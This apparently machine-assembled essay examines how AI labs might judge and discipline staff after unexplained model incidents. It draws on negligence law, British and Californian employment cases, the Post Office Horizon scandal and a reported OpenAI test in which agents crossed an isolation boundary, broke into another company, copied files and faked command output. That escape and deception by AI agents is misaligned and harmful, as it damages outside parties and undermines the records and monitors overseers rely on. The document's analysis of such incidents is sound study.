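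One such explanation is that the on-call staff may have been looking for an outside intruder. If so, learning that the activity came from OpenAI's own test would have reassured them, and they may have thought that judging the models' behaviour was another team's job. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". But the responders had also seen agents communicating across a boundary meant to keep them apart, and a colleague might reasonably expect them to have treated that as alarming in itself.

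Pressure from executives may also have contributed. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring the models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes security reports seriously. The article does not connect this exchange to the on-call staff, but an investigator should ask whether they had heard the same message.

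The public facts are consistent with a sensible judgement, an understandable mistake or a careless mistake. Anyone who chooses between these without knowing the staff's reasons is probably judging by what happened in July.

### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI's wording about the early signals shows how easily hindsight gets into such a judgement. Its technical report says only that the signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. Its blog post uses "should", which implies that a person or part of the organisation fell short of a norm, but the post doesn't identify the norm or who fell short of it.

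The blog post also makes this judgement "with the benefit of hindsight", which is an odd basis for it. Hindsight isn't needed to recognise signals that called for a response at the time, and if their importance is clear only in hindsight, missing it was not a breach. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* blurs the distinction further. It reports that OpenAI admitted it "should have spotted" the problem sooner, but supports this with the sentence that says "could". A panel member who had read only the press coverage might start out believing that OpenAI had already found a breach.

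### What changes when the rule comes first

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that would make some of these judgements much easier. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. It aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting the activity, so a pause might come up to about an hour after detection. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

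Without such a rule, a reviewer has to decide whether it was reasonable to let a run continue, and hindsight can affect every part of that decision. Under the rule, the reviewer mostly checks records to find out when the page arrived, how severe the alert was, and what the responders had established by the thirtieth minute. The rule also helps an engineer who stops an expensive run over something that turns out to be harmless, because she no longer has to prove that she was right to worry.

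It is less clear that the rule would have settled the matter on 27 June. OpenAI discusses the rule alongside the monitors that read its models' reasoning, but the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI also hasn't said how severe it would now consider a port sweep during a hacking test.

The term "false positive" also needs a definition. The responders in June had confirmed that the activity was real. If an alert is false only when the activity did not happen, they would have had to pause the run. But an engineer might also call an alert false if she thinks the activity was harmless, and under that definition the responders could have let the run continue. OpenAI should define the term before the next severe alert, because otherwise a panel may choose the stricter definition after the damage is done.

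The rule did not exist in June, so nobody can fairly apply it to the staff who were on call then. Breaking it now would not automatically make someone culpable either. If a responder gets two severe pages at three in the morning and pauses one run after 28 minutes and the other after 50, the panel still has to ask Reason's question of whether the procedure was workable.

### Who draws the line

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to sorting conduct this way. In *Just Culture* (2007) he argues that people draw the line between honest error and recklessness afterwards, rather than discovering it in the act, so the most important question is who has the power to draw it. In a lab that would usually be managers, some of whom may have set the deadline or left the procedure vague. They can call an engineer's decision reckless without anyone examining the managers' own decisions.

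Dekker's alternative is a restorative just culture. The organisation asks who has been harmed, what they need, and who is obliged to meet that need, rather than which rule someone broke and what penalty they deserve. The people involved may have to explain themselves to those they affected and help repair the harm, which can be more demanding than accepting a written warning.

These questions are particularly useful when the cause is unclear. Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had taken and which of its credentials were no longer safe. The on-call staff may have needed support after seeing journalists discuss their decision. OpenAI could meet both needs without knowing why the agents attacked or whether anyone had been careless.

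The best-known attempt to put this into practice is at Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in north-west England. Kaur and colleagues (2019) reported that suspensions and dismissals fell after the trust adopted a restorative approach. But Dekker was one of the researchers. They also compared the trust with its own past rather than with similar trusts that had kept their old policies, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

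A defender of Reason or Marx can accept that people draw the line and still think a company needs one. Without a written line, managers will draw their own in private, and staff will be unable to predict or contest their decisions. Dekker's objection is a better argument for changing who decides than for abandoning the categories. A lab could put the employee's peers on the panel, add someone from outside her chain of command, and require the panel to apply the same questions to the managers who approved the work. This would make it harder for one manager to shift the blame, although the company would still have influence because it appoints the panel.

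The restorative approach also depends on people being honest. It is little help when someone has sabotaged a training run or deleted the logs, and a lab that relied on it alone would have to improvise a response. For most other incidents, its questions are probably a better starting point than trying to decide which category of fault applies.

When the cause of an incident is unclear, the main danger of having an engineer meet the people her lab has harmed is that she will feel pressure to apologize for causing the harm, even if nobody knows whether she did. The lab should ask Dana to describe what she changed and to help close the openings, but not to tell the owner of the outside server that the files got out because of her.

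## Negligence and proof when causation is not shown

If the owner of the outside server in Dana's case sues the lab for compensation, he will normally have to prove that the lab's carelessness caused his loss. But the lab can discipline Dana for failing to do her job with reasonable care, even if nobody ever learns how the files got out.

### The elements of negligence

Under English and American law, someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove four things on the balance of probabilities, which means that each is more likely than not:

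- **Duty:** the defendant had to take reasonable care not to harm people in the claimant's position.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than that.
- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the kind of harm that made the care necessary.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss for which the law allows compensation.

Suppose again that Dana skipped the approval. The lab's records would show her breach, but causation would be much harder to prove, because in the lab's replays the model sent files out about as often with only the older opening as with both. A claimant who sued Dana personally could not show that following the rule would have protected him.

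He has a better case against the lab, because it controlled both openings and employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff carelessly cause at work. If leaving the older opening in place was also careless, he doesn't have to show which one the model used, since either way the files left through a gap that the lab should have closed. The missing traffic records might therefore not affect whether the lab has to pay, even though they are the only evidence that could connect Dana's change to the harm. The lab might still argue that it owed him no duty, because courts are often reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

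An employee also owes her employer a duty of reasonable care, and she can breach it without causing any damage. In *Wincanton PLC v Atkinson & Anor*, two workers had failed to renew their licences. The lapse did their employer no harm, and the employment tribunal that first heard the case treated this as decisive. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was an error, because the lapse could have caused very serious problems and financial losses.

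A lab should therefore word an accusation carefully. If it accuses Dana of skipping an approval she knew she needed, it has to show that she knowingly skipped it. Accusing her of causing the leak would require the lab to prove a cause that its own investigators could not establish.

### How much care was reasonable

A written rule, such as OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for responders, makes a breach fairly easy to recognise. Without one, a court has to decide how much care was reasonable. A well-known method for deciding this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour that was moored in New York harbour in January 1944. A tugboat's crew and some helpers retied the barge's lines, and it later broke away, crashed and sank. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, was not aboard. According to Hand (1947), the barge's hire had included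 his services, apparently only between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m.

Learned Hand, the appeal judge, had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* summarises the rule as requiring the owner to take the precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*. Hand concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear part of the loss.

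Suppose pausing a test run costs a lab $50,000, and an escape by the model would cost $20 million. If the risk of an escape is 1%, the expected loss is $200,000, so the lab should pause. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $20,000, and the lab may reasonably let the run continue. The expected loss equals the cost of pausing when the risk is 0.25%, or one escape in every 400 such runs.

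The loss, *L*, has to include harm to other people. A manager who counts only her own company's costs might put *L* at $2 million and decide against a pause that counting the full loss would require.

A pause may also remove only part of the risk, because the agents would probably find another way out later. If it would prevent one escape in five, then even at a 1% risk it saves an expected $40,000, which is less than it costs. At OpenAI, for example, stopping the run after the alert of 27 June 2026 might only have delayed the break-in. Not knowing what a pause would have prevented can therefore make it harder to establish a breach, as well as causation.

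Usually nobody knows the risk this precisely. An engineer might know only that it is either 0.1% or 1%, and both seem equally likely. Her average estimate is 0.55%, which gives an expected loss of $110,000, so she should pause. When the possible loss is this large, not knowing the risk is usually a reason for more caution.

But a disciplinary panel should find a breach only if the engineer's estimate of the risk was clearly unreasonable given what she knew, or if she didn't try to consider the risk. A wrong answer to this calculation isn't always misconduct, because two sensible engineers could put the risk at 0.2% and 0.3% and reach opposite decisions. If she didn't have authority to spend the $50,000, her duty was to tell someone who did.

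### When courts relax the proof of causation

Requiring strict proof of causation can leave a victim with nothing even when somebody was plainly careless, so courts have made several exceptions. Each exception makes more sense for deciding who should pay for a loss than for deciding whom to punish, which limits its use to a manager considering whether to discipline an engineer whose part in an incident is unclear.

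The oldest legal rule for such cases is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor of a dealer's building onto a man in the street. The man couldn't show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court inferred negligence because barrels do not usually fall out of buildings unless someone is careless. A court may draw this inference when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and the evidence does not point to anyone else. The defendant can still offer another explanation.

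The rule of res ipsa loquitur, which lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that occurred, fits AI incidents badly. People have enough experience of barrels to judge that one rarely falls on a passer-by unless someone was careless, but nobody knows how often a carefully run model will escape from its test environment anyway. Control over a model is also usually spread over several teams. The California Supreme Court did apply the rule to a team in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The court expected the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened, because he had been unconscious and had no other way of finding out. A lab that suspects its own staff is in a much stronger position than that patient, because it can read the logs, question everyone and keep better records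 next time.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California fired carelessly in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. The court required each man to prove that he had not fired it, and since neither could, both were liable for the whole injury. The court thought it fairer to risk making a careless man pay for an injury he hadn't caused than to leave an innocent victim without compensation. This reasoning applies only if both men were careless. If two engineers each skipped an approval, a lab can discipline each of them for skipping it without deciding whose change let the model escape. But *Summers* gives the lab no reason to treat both as guilty if only one of them skipped it.

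*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more possible culprits. Women had taken a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. One daughter sued but could not find out which of around 200 manufacturers had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could show that it had not made the pills. The rule depends on the products being practically identical, and many other American courts have refused to adopt it.

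Market-share liability, as in *Sindell*, is easier to defend than discipline on the same basis because damages can be divided and the cases repeat. A company with a tenth of the market pays about a tenth of each claim, so over many claims it pays for roughly the harm it did. A lab cannot divide a dismissal among the engineers who might have caused an incident, and an engineer will not go through enough incidents for her punishments to average out to what she deserves.

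*Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services*, decided in 2002 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, is the case most like an unexplained AI incident. Several workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after more than one employer had negligently exposed them to it. Doctors could not determine which exposure had caused the disease. The Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable. English courts have since kept this exception narrow, and most claimants must still prove causation in the ordinary way.

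A training decision might similarly increase the risk of an escape, even if nobody can show that it caused a particular one. But doctors already knew that asbestos causes mesothelioma, whereas a lab may have no good evidence that the decision raised the risk. If the lab does have that evidence, the panel can consider the risk an engineer knowingly created when judging how serious her conduct was. She created that risk whether or not the model later escaped, so *Fairchild* gives the lab no reason to punish her more severely for the escape.

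### What an employer has to believe

Employment law asks less of an employer than negligence law asks of a claimant. In Britain the leading case is *British Home Stores v. Burchell*, decided in 1978, about a shop worker whom her employer suspected of dishonesty over staff purchases. The employment tribunal whose decision came before the appeal judges in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr T Singh v DHL Services Ltd* set out the *Burchell* test in three parts:

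1. The employer believed that the employee was guilty of misconduct.
2. It had reasonable grounds for that belief.
3. By the time it formed the belief, it had investigated as much as was reasonable in the circumstances.

The lower tribunal in *Singh* wrongly required the employer to prove all three. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said in *British Telecommunications PLC v Daniels* that this was the law only from 1978 to 1980. An employer still has to prove its reason for the dismissal, but neither side has the burden of proving whether the grounds and the investigation were reasonable.

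According to Personnel Today, an employer doesn't have to prove guilt to a criminal standard or run anything like a criminal investigation. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr B Bylett Others v Eurotunnel Services Ltd* confirms that a conclusion on the balance of probabilities is enough, though dismissal must also be within the range of responses of a reasonable employer. The tribunal does not retry the accusation. In *Mr W Davies and others v Veolia ES Merseyside Halton Limited*, the judges noted that they did not have to decide whether the workers had actually committed the misconduct.

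An employer can still lose if its evidence is poor. In *William Hill Organisation Ltd v Steele and Another*, the company had dismissed betting shop assistants for fraud. The tribunal found defects in the investigation and, more importantly, held that the company could not reasonably have believed the assistants were guilty on the evidence it had. The company appealed and lost.

If a lab says that Dana knowingly skipped an approval, all three parts of the *Burchell* test concern that act. The lab needs reasonable grounds for believing that the approval applied, that she knew about it and that she went ahead without it. It does not need to explain why the model copied the files. A dismissal can be fair in law even if she did nothing wrong, and it does not become unfair if the missing records turn up a year later and clear her.

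California has a similar rule for some workers. *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall Internat., Inc* (Brown, 1998) is the state supreme court's decision about Ralph Cotran, a senior vice-president at an insurance brokerage whom two colleagues had accused of sexual harassment. The firm's investigator interviewed 21 people, including five Cotran had suggested, and concluded that the harassment had more likely than not occurred. The firm dismissed him. A jury later decided that he had done none of it and put his lost earnings at $1.78 million.

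The supreme court ordered a new trial because the jury should instead have considered whether the firm had acted in good faith, after an appropriate investigation, and on reasonable grounds for believing the accusation. Brown argued that a decision to dismiss may depend on "intractable factual uncertainties", and that employers could not run a workplace if they needed a signed confession or an eyewitness before acting. But the employer still needs substantial evidence, and must tell the employee about the accusation and let her respond. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result, added that the chance to respond is worthless if the employer has already decided.

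Justice Kennard disagreed about what good cause should mean. She thought an employer that promises to dismiss people only for good cause should be able to dismiss them for misconduct only if they actually committed it, unless the parties had agreed otherwise. To make this rule less harsh on honest employers, she would have limited damages to lost wages if the company offered a wrongly accused worker her job back.

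Kennard's proposal didn't become law, but it would suit AI labs better than the majority's rule, because labs may learn the cause of an incident long after someone has left. A lab could voluntarily promise to offer a dismissed engineer her job back, with the lost pay, if new evidence clears her. This promise would also give the lab a reason to be cautious about dismissing people.

*Cotran* protects only employees who have an implied agreement that their employer will dismiss them only for good cause. Otherwise, California law presumes that an employer may end the job at any time, for any lawful reason. An engineer in San Francisco without a good-cause agreement therefore can't rely on *Cotran*, however weak the evidence against her. As Mosk noted, a contract can define good cause more strictly, and union agreements follow their own rules. A lab whose staff have no good-cause agreement can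 choose to write the *Cotran* standard into its policy.

### Dismissing a whole group

When an employer knows that misconduct occurred but cannot tell who was responsible, British courts have allowed it, within limits, to dismiss everyone who might be guilty. In *Monie v. Coral Racing* (1980), money had disappeared from a betting company's safe, and the suspects were a manager and his assistant. According to Brightmine's summary, *Monie v Coral Racing Ltd*, the Court of Appeal ruled that it may be reasonable to dismiss both suspects if the employer reasonably believes that one or both were dishonest and cannot determine which.

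*Parr v. Whitbread* (1990) applied the idea to the staff of a shop that sold alcohol, after another theft. According to Brightmine's *Misconduct*, such dismissals may be fair if the act was serious enough to justify dismissing one person who had certainly done it, and the employer investigated properly but still could not identify the culprit. The employer must also have reasonable grounds for deciding who belongs in the group, and every member must have been individually capable of the act.

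An employer may even keep one member of the group and dismiss the rest. Brightmine's *Frames Snooker Centre v Boyce* reports that the employer needs "solid and sensible grounds" for treating them differently, but that these need not concern the offence. This rule is troubling because a senior engineer's value to the company could count as such a ground.

These cases involved dishonesty, but *Gross negligence* (Ainley, 1981) describes one about careless work. A company vehicle's gearbox seized up, and engineers found half a pint of oil where there should have been 12 pints. The two fitters who had serviced the vehicle ten days earlier had both signed a report that they had checked and topped up the oil. They argued that the gearbox had been out of their sight since then. The appeal tribunal held that the company had to be satisfied about the cause only on the balance of probabilities, and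 did not have to rule out every other possibility. It upheld both dismissals.

Ainley thought that if employers could not dismiss both people, they would have to keep two employees they could no longer trust. He also suggested that dismissing both would remind other staff that a company cannot tolerate such negligence. The first argument has some force, but the second is weak because it could justify dismissing almost anyone.

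The gearbox case would help an AI lab less than it seems. Both fitters had signed the same statement, so each had vouched for work that the company reasonably believed nobody had done. At a lab, dozens of people may be able to change a training run without any of them vouching for the result. A gearbox can also lose its oil in only a few ways, whereas a model's behaviour can have many causes, some involving no misconduct. The British cases rest on the assumption that someone in the group is guilty, and a lab often can't be sure of that after an unexplained AI incident.

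Other legal systems are less willing to allow group dismissals. Polity's *Buckshot dismissals are risky* (2017) describes a South African case in which a company dismissed fifteen workers after someone dumped rock down a borehole. The arbitrator upheld five of the dismissals, because some evidence implicated those workers individually, and ordered the company to take back the other ten. In a second case, a shop dismissed its entire staff over missing stock and had to reinstate those who challenged the decision.

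### How sure is sure enough

The balance of probabilities standard gives equal weight to the mistakes of dismissing an innocent engineer and keeping a careless one. A lab may reasonably think the first is much worse, and it can work out how much more certain it should therefore be before dismissing someone.

Let *p* be the probability that a person is culpable, *C*₁ the cost of punishing her if she is innocent, and *C*₂ the cost of sparing her if she is culpable. If the lab punishes her, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. If it spares her, the expected cost is *pC*₂. Punishing her is the better choice only when:

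(1 − *p*)*C*₁ < *pC*₂

Adding *pC*₁ to both sides gives *C*₁ < *p*(*C*₁ + *C*₂), so the lab should act only if:

*p* > *C*₁ ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

The costs in this table are invented, and only their ratio matters:

| Measure | *C*₁ | *C*₂ | Probability of culpability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 4 | 1 | More than 80% |
| Any measure for which the two mistakes are equally bad | 1 | 1 | More than 50% |
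| A second person checks her changes for two weeks | 1 | 4 | More than 20% |

The low figure for the last measure is acceptable only if the measure is mild and easy to reverse, because most of the people it affects may be innocent. If two weeks become six months, or colleagues hear about it and assume she is guilty, *C*₁ rises and the lab needs stronger evidence to continue.

The formula uses the probability that Dana is culpable, which usually depends on more than one fact. Suppose the lab is 90% sure that she made the change without approval, and 70% sure that, if she did, she knew she needed it. The probability that she knowingly skipped approval is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. That is more likely than not, but below the 80% needed for dismissal.

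The same reasoning counts against most group dismissals. If exactly one of two equally suspected people is guilty, each has a 50% probability of guilt, and with four suspects the figure is 25%. A lab that requires an 80% probability of guilt could not dismiss any of them, even where a British tribunal would allow it. To justify dismissing both people in a pair, the lab would have to believe that keeping the culprit is at least as bad as dismissing an innocent person.

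The lab might sometimes believe that, for example if one of the two has sabotaged a training run and could do it again. But it can often prevent a repeat by restricting what both of them can change. Keeping a culprit on the staff would then do less harm, so the lab would need a higher probability of guilt to dismiss anyone. If the restrictions cut *C*₂ from 1 to 0.5 while *C*₁ stays at 4, the threshold rises from 80% to about 89%.

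These numbers are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, and nobody can measure the harm of a wrongful dismissal precisely. The formula is still useful because using it requires a lab to state which mistake it considers worse, and by how much. The lab should do this before any incident, because managers who have just watched a model break into another company are likely to exaggerate the danger of keeping the suspect employed.

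### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The formula gives the wrong answer if the employer has ruled out the real cause before estimating the probability. One example is the British Post Office's treatment of its sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to explain or repay it, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters.

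Horizon had faults that could produce false shortfalls. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired a public inquiry, found in the first volume of its final report that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version, used until 2010, could make errors. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) quotes him as writing that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

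About 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison and that the Post Office wrongly suspended thousands or ended their contracts. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result. One was Martin Griffiths, who died in 2013 after being falsely accused of stealing £100,000, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

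The Post Office's reasoning resembled *res ipsa loquitur*. It reasoned that money was missing and the sub-postmaster controlled the branch, so she must have taken or lost it. That inference is sound only if nothing else could explain the shortfall. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a given year theft causes a shortfall in one of every 1,000 branches and software errors cause shortfalls in two. If those are the only causes, the probability that a particular shortfall is theft is one in three, but an investigator who assumes that the software never makes mistakes will put it at 100%.

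A stricter standard of proof doesn't correct this kind of error. The criminal courts that convicted sub-postmasters required proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than any employer uses. The faults in Horizon would have been the main reason for doubt, but the defendants could rarely prove them because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical evidence.

The Post Office also had plenty of warning. Computer Weekly reported the experiences of seven sub-postmasters in 2009 (*Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*), six years before the end of the period covered by the inquiry's figure for convictions. The Post Office later spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving in court that Horizon was to blame. It has since apologised and admitted, in *We apologise unreservedly*, that it "did not listen to postmasters".

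Holding the people who made these decisions responsible has taken much longer. By mid-2025 police were investigating more than 45 people, but Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police were waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before recommending charges. That report had been delayed until September 2026 at the earliest.

Like the Post Office, an AI lab relies on records from its own software to decide what people did. The lab also has commercial reasons to blame a careless engineer rather than a defective product. Two important differences are that most sub-postmasters were contractors rather than employees, and that few labs would prosecute an engineer over a network setting. A lab's records may also be less reliable than Horizon's, because agents can fake the output of their commands, as some did during the Hugging Face incident.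 If an agent can use an engineer's account, a log entry under her name doesn't establish that she made the change.

Before a lab treats a log as proof that an engineer made a change, it should ask someone outside the team that built the system to look for other explanations, including that the agent made the change itself. It should also tell the engineer about any known faults in the logging and search for similar cases elsewhere in the company. If three engineers on separate teams deny making the same kind of change, the lab should test its logging before it disciplines any of them.

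## Fair procedure for staff under investigation

The sub-postmasters had to answer accusations based on software they could not inspect. An engineer under investigation at an AI lab can be in a similar position, because the lab holds the logs, employs most of the people who can interpret them, and can cut off her access the same day. A fair procedure reduces this imbalance. It usually includes a specific written charge, access to the evidence, time and expert help to respond, an impartial decision-maker, written reasons, consistency with earlier cases, and an appeal.

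### What each part protects against

A specific written charge stops the accusation from changing whenever the theory of the incident changes. Investigators may suspect in the first week that Dana's network change let the files out, and in the third week that the older opening did. If they have written nothing down, they can move from accusing her of causing the leak to accusing her of skipping an approval, and then to a general complaint that she is careless about security. In the version of the case where she did skip the approval, a usable charge might read:

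> On Monday at 11:20 you opened the test network to outside traffic. The network policy required your team lead's approval. We believe you knew this and did not ask for approval. We do not claim that your change caused Thursday's file transfer. If we find that you knowingly skipped the approval, you could lose your job.

Dana also needs to see the evidence, including anything that helps her. In an AI lab, the evidence should include known faults in the logging and a description of how investigators searched the records. The choice of search can change what the evidence seems to show, as it did with OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in, so Dana should be able to ask for a wider search. The disciplinary team should not read the interview notes from the learning inquiry, but Dana should be free to use her own interview if she thinks it supports her.

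An employee under investigation may need several weeks to prepare. If it takes four days to replay the incident 200 times, a hearing on the third day is too early. Even if she knows her network well, she may be unable to judge whether an agent could have made a change from her account. She then needs help from someone with the right expertise, such as a colleague from another team or an outside specialist. To protect its trade secrets, the lab can ask the specialist to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the files on its premises.

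An impartial decision-maker is harder than usual to find after an unexplained incident, because many senior people have a stake in which explanation is accepted. Blaming the network reflects badly on Dana's team lead, blaming the training reflects badly on whoever ran it, and blaming the pace of testing reflects badly on the executive who set it. The investigator should not decide either, having spent weeks building a case. A small lab may have to ask a board member who had no part in the work to decide, or hire someone to do it.

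The decision-maker should state in writing which facts she accepted, how sure she was of them and what she could not establish. Suppose researchers discover a year later that the model used the older opening. If the lab dismissed Dana only for knowingly skipping an approval, the discovery does not undermine its decision, but if it dismissed her for causing the leak, she has a strong case for getting her job back. Without written reasons, nobody can be sure why the lab dismissed her.

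Consistency means comparing an employee's conduct with similar conduct by others, whatever it led to. If ten other engineers skipped the same approval as Dana that year and got a reminder, a lab that dismisses her is punishing her for what the model did next. To check for this, the decision-maker needs a record of earlier cases with the names removed.

An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the original decision. Companies often give staff a week or two to appeal, which suits a dispute about what someone said in a meeting, but technical evidence can take months to appear. A lab could keep the short deadline and add a right to reopen the case when new technical evidence emerges.

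A lab that suspects a leak or sabotage can act immediately, even if a fair investigation takes a month. It can restrict the employee's access, keep paying her, and tell her colleagues that it has reached no conclusion. These steps address the usual objection that fair procedure is too slow.

### What the law requires

Most of this is good practice rather than a legal duty in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Google DeepMind is based in London, where British law goes further, mainly through a code of practice from Acas, a public body that helps resolve workplace disputes. Germany, where OpenAI and Anthropic have announced offices, relies on labour courts and on works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company.

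| Part | California, private employer | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific written charge | No duty | Acas Code | Before dismissing someone on suspicion, the employer must put the suspicion to her, though not necessarily in writing |
| Access to evidence | No duty, but she can ask for a copy of her personnel file | Acas Code: normally copies of the written evidence | She can inspect her personnel file |
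| Time and help | No duty, though union members can have a representative at an investigative interview | Acas Code on time to prepare; legal right to bring a companion | Reasonable time to answer a suspicion |
| Impartial decision-maker | No duty | Acas Code: where practicable, one person investigates and another decides | No duty inside the company, but a labour court can review the dismissal |
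| Written reasons | No duty | Legal right on request, after a minimum period of service | Legal right on request after an immediate dismissal |
| Consistency | No general duty, but discrimination is illegal | Tribunals may consider truly similar cases | No general duty, but courts weigh the circumstances of each case |
| Appeal | No duty | Acas Code | No internal appeal, but she has three weeks to sue |

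California law presumes that employment is "at-will", meaning that either side can end it at any time and the employer need not give a reason. There are three main exceptions. An employer may have promised to dismiss people only for good cause, as in *Cotran*. It also may not dismiss someone for a reason that violates an important public policy. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the state supreme court let a man sue an oil company that he said had fired him for refusing to help fix prices. Finally, various statutes forbid dismissals that discriminate or that punish people for reporting illegal conduct.

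An at-will employer can therefore stay silent about its reasons, but giving a false or shifting explanation is risky. If the employee sues under one of the exceptions to at-will employment, she can use that explanation as evidence that the employer is hiding an illegal reason.

California requires some public employers to follow a fuller procedure than private ones. Under *Skelly v. State Personnel Board* (1975), before dismissing a permanent employee, the state must provide the charges, the reasons and the material behind them, and a chance to respond. Engineers at private labs do not have these rights, even if they do the same job as an engineer at a state agency.

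Section 980 of the California Labor Code generally forbids private employers from asking employees for their personal social media, a term it defines broadly enough to include instant messages. But an employer may ask for material it reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation, if it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

In Britain, an employee can normally claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. Breaking the Acas Code is not itself unlawful, but a tribunal takes it into account and can raise compensation by up to 25% if the employer's failure was unreasonable. The employee's companion at the hearing must be a colleague or a trade union representative, who can speak but can't answer questions for the employee. The employee has no legal right to a technical expert.

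A British employer usually cannot defend an unfair procedure by arguing that a fair one would have led to the same result. The House of Lords established this in *Polkey v A E Dayton Services* (1987), although a tribunal can reduce the compensation if dismissal was likely anyway. The rule is useful after an AI incident because managers who are sure they know who caused it may see little point in hearing that person's response.

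German law protects most employees from unfair dismissal after six months if the employer has more than about ten staff at the site. If there is a works council, the employer must explain its reasons to the council before every dismissal. The council has a week to respond, or three days if the employer wants to dismiss someone immediately. It can't normally veto the dismissal, but a dismissal without this consultation is void, however strong the evidence.

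German courts also allow "dismissal on suspicion", in which an employer dismisses someone it strongly suspects of serious misconduct, even if it cannot prove the charge. The employer must first do everything reasonable to clear up the facts, including hearing the employee's side. Courts have accepted that an employee who is later cleared may be entitled to return. The doctrine suits a lab that suspects sabotage better than one that simply can't explain its model, because the suspicion has to rest on objective facts about that particular person.

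A works council can also affect what evidence exists, because it has a say in whether an employer introduces software that can monitor employees. A German lab may therefore need the council's agreement before logging what each engineer does.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, but did not accuse them of causing an incident. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

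Much of the background is a dispute over whether people will still be able to read AI models' reasoning, as investigators did after the Hugging Face break-in. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a paper urging developers to preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

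According to The Wall Street Journal, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it before he shared a version with Greenblatt that left out company secrets.

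Korbak had his own reason to be in touch with Greenblatt, because METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Korbak said they communicated through OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak. The Journal reports that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers, among others, into meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats that Balesni and his colleagues had with Greenblatt. Security officers examined the phones and found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete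 messages automatically.

About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

#### OpenAI's account

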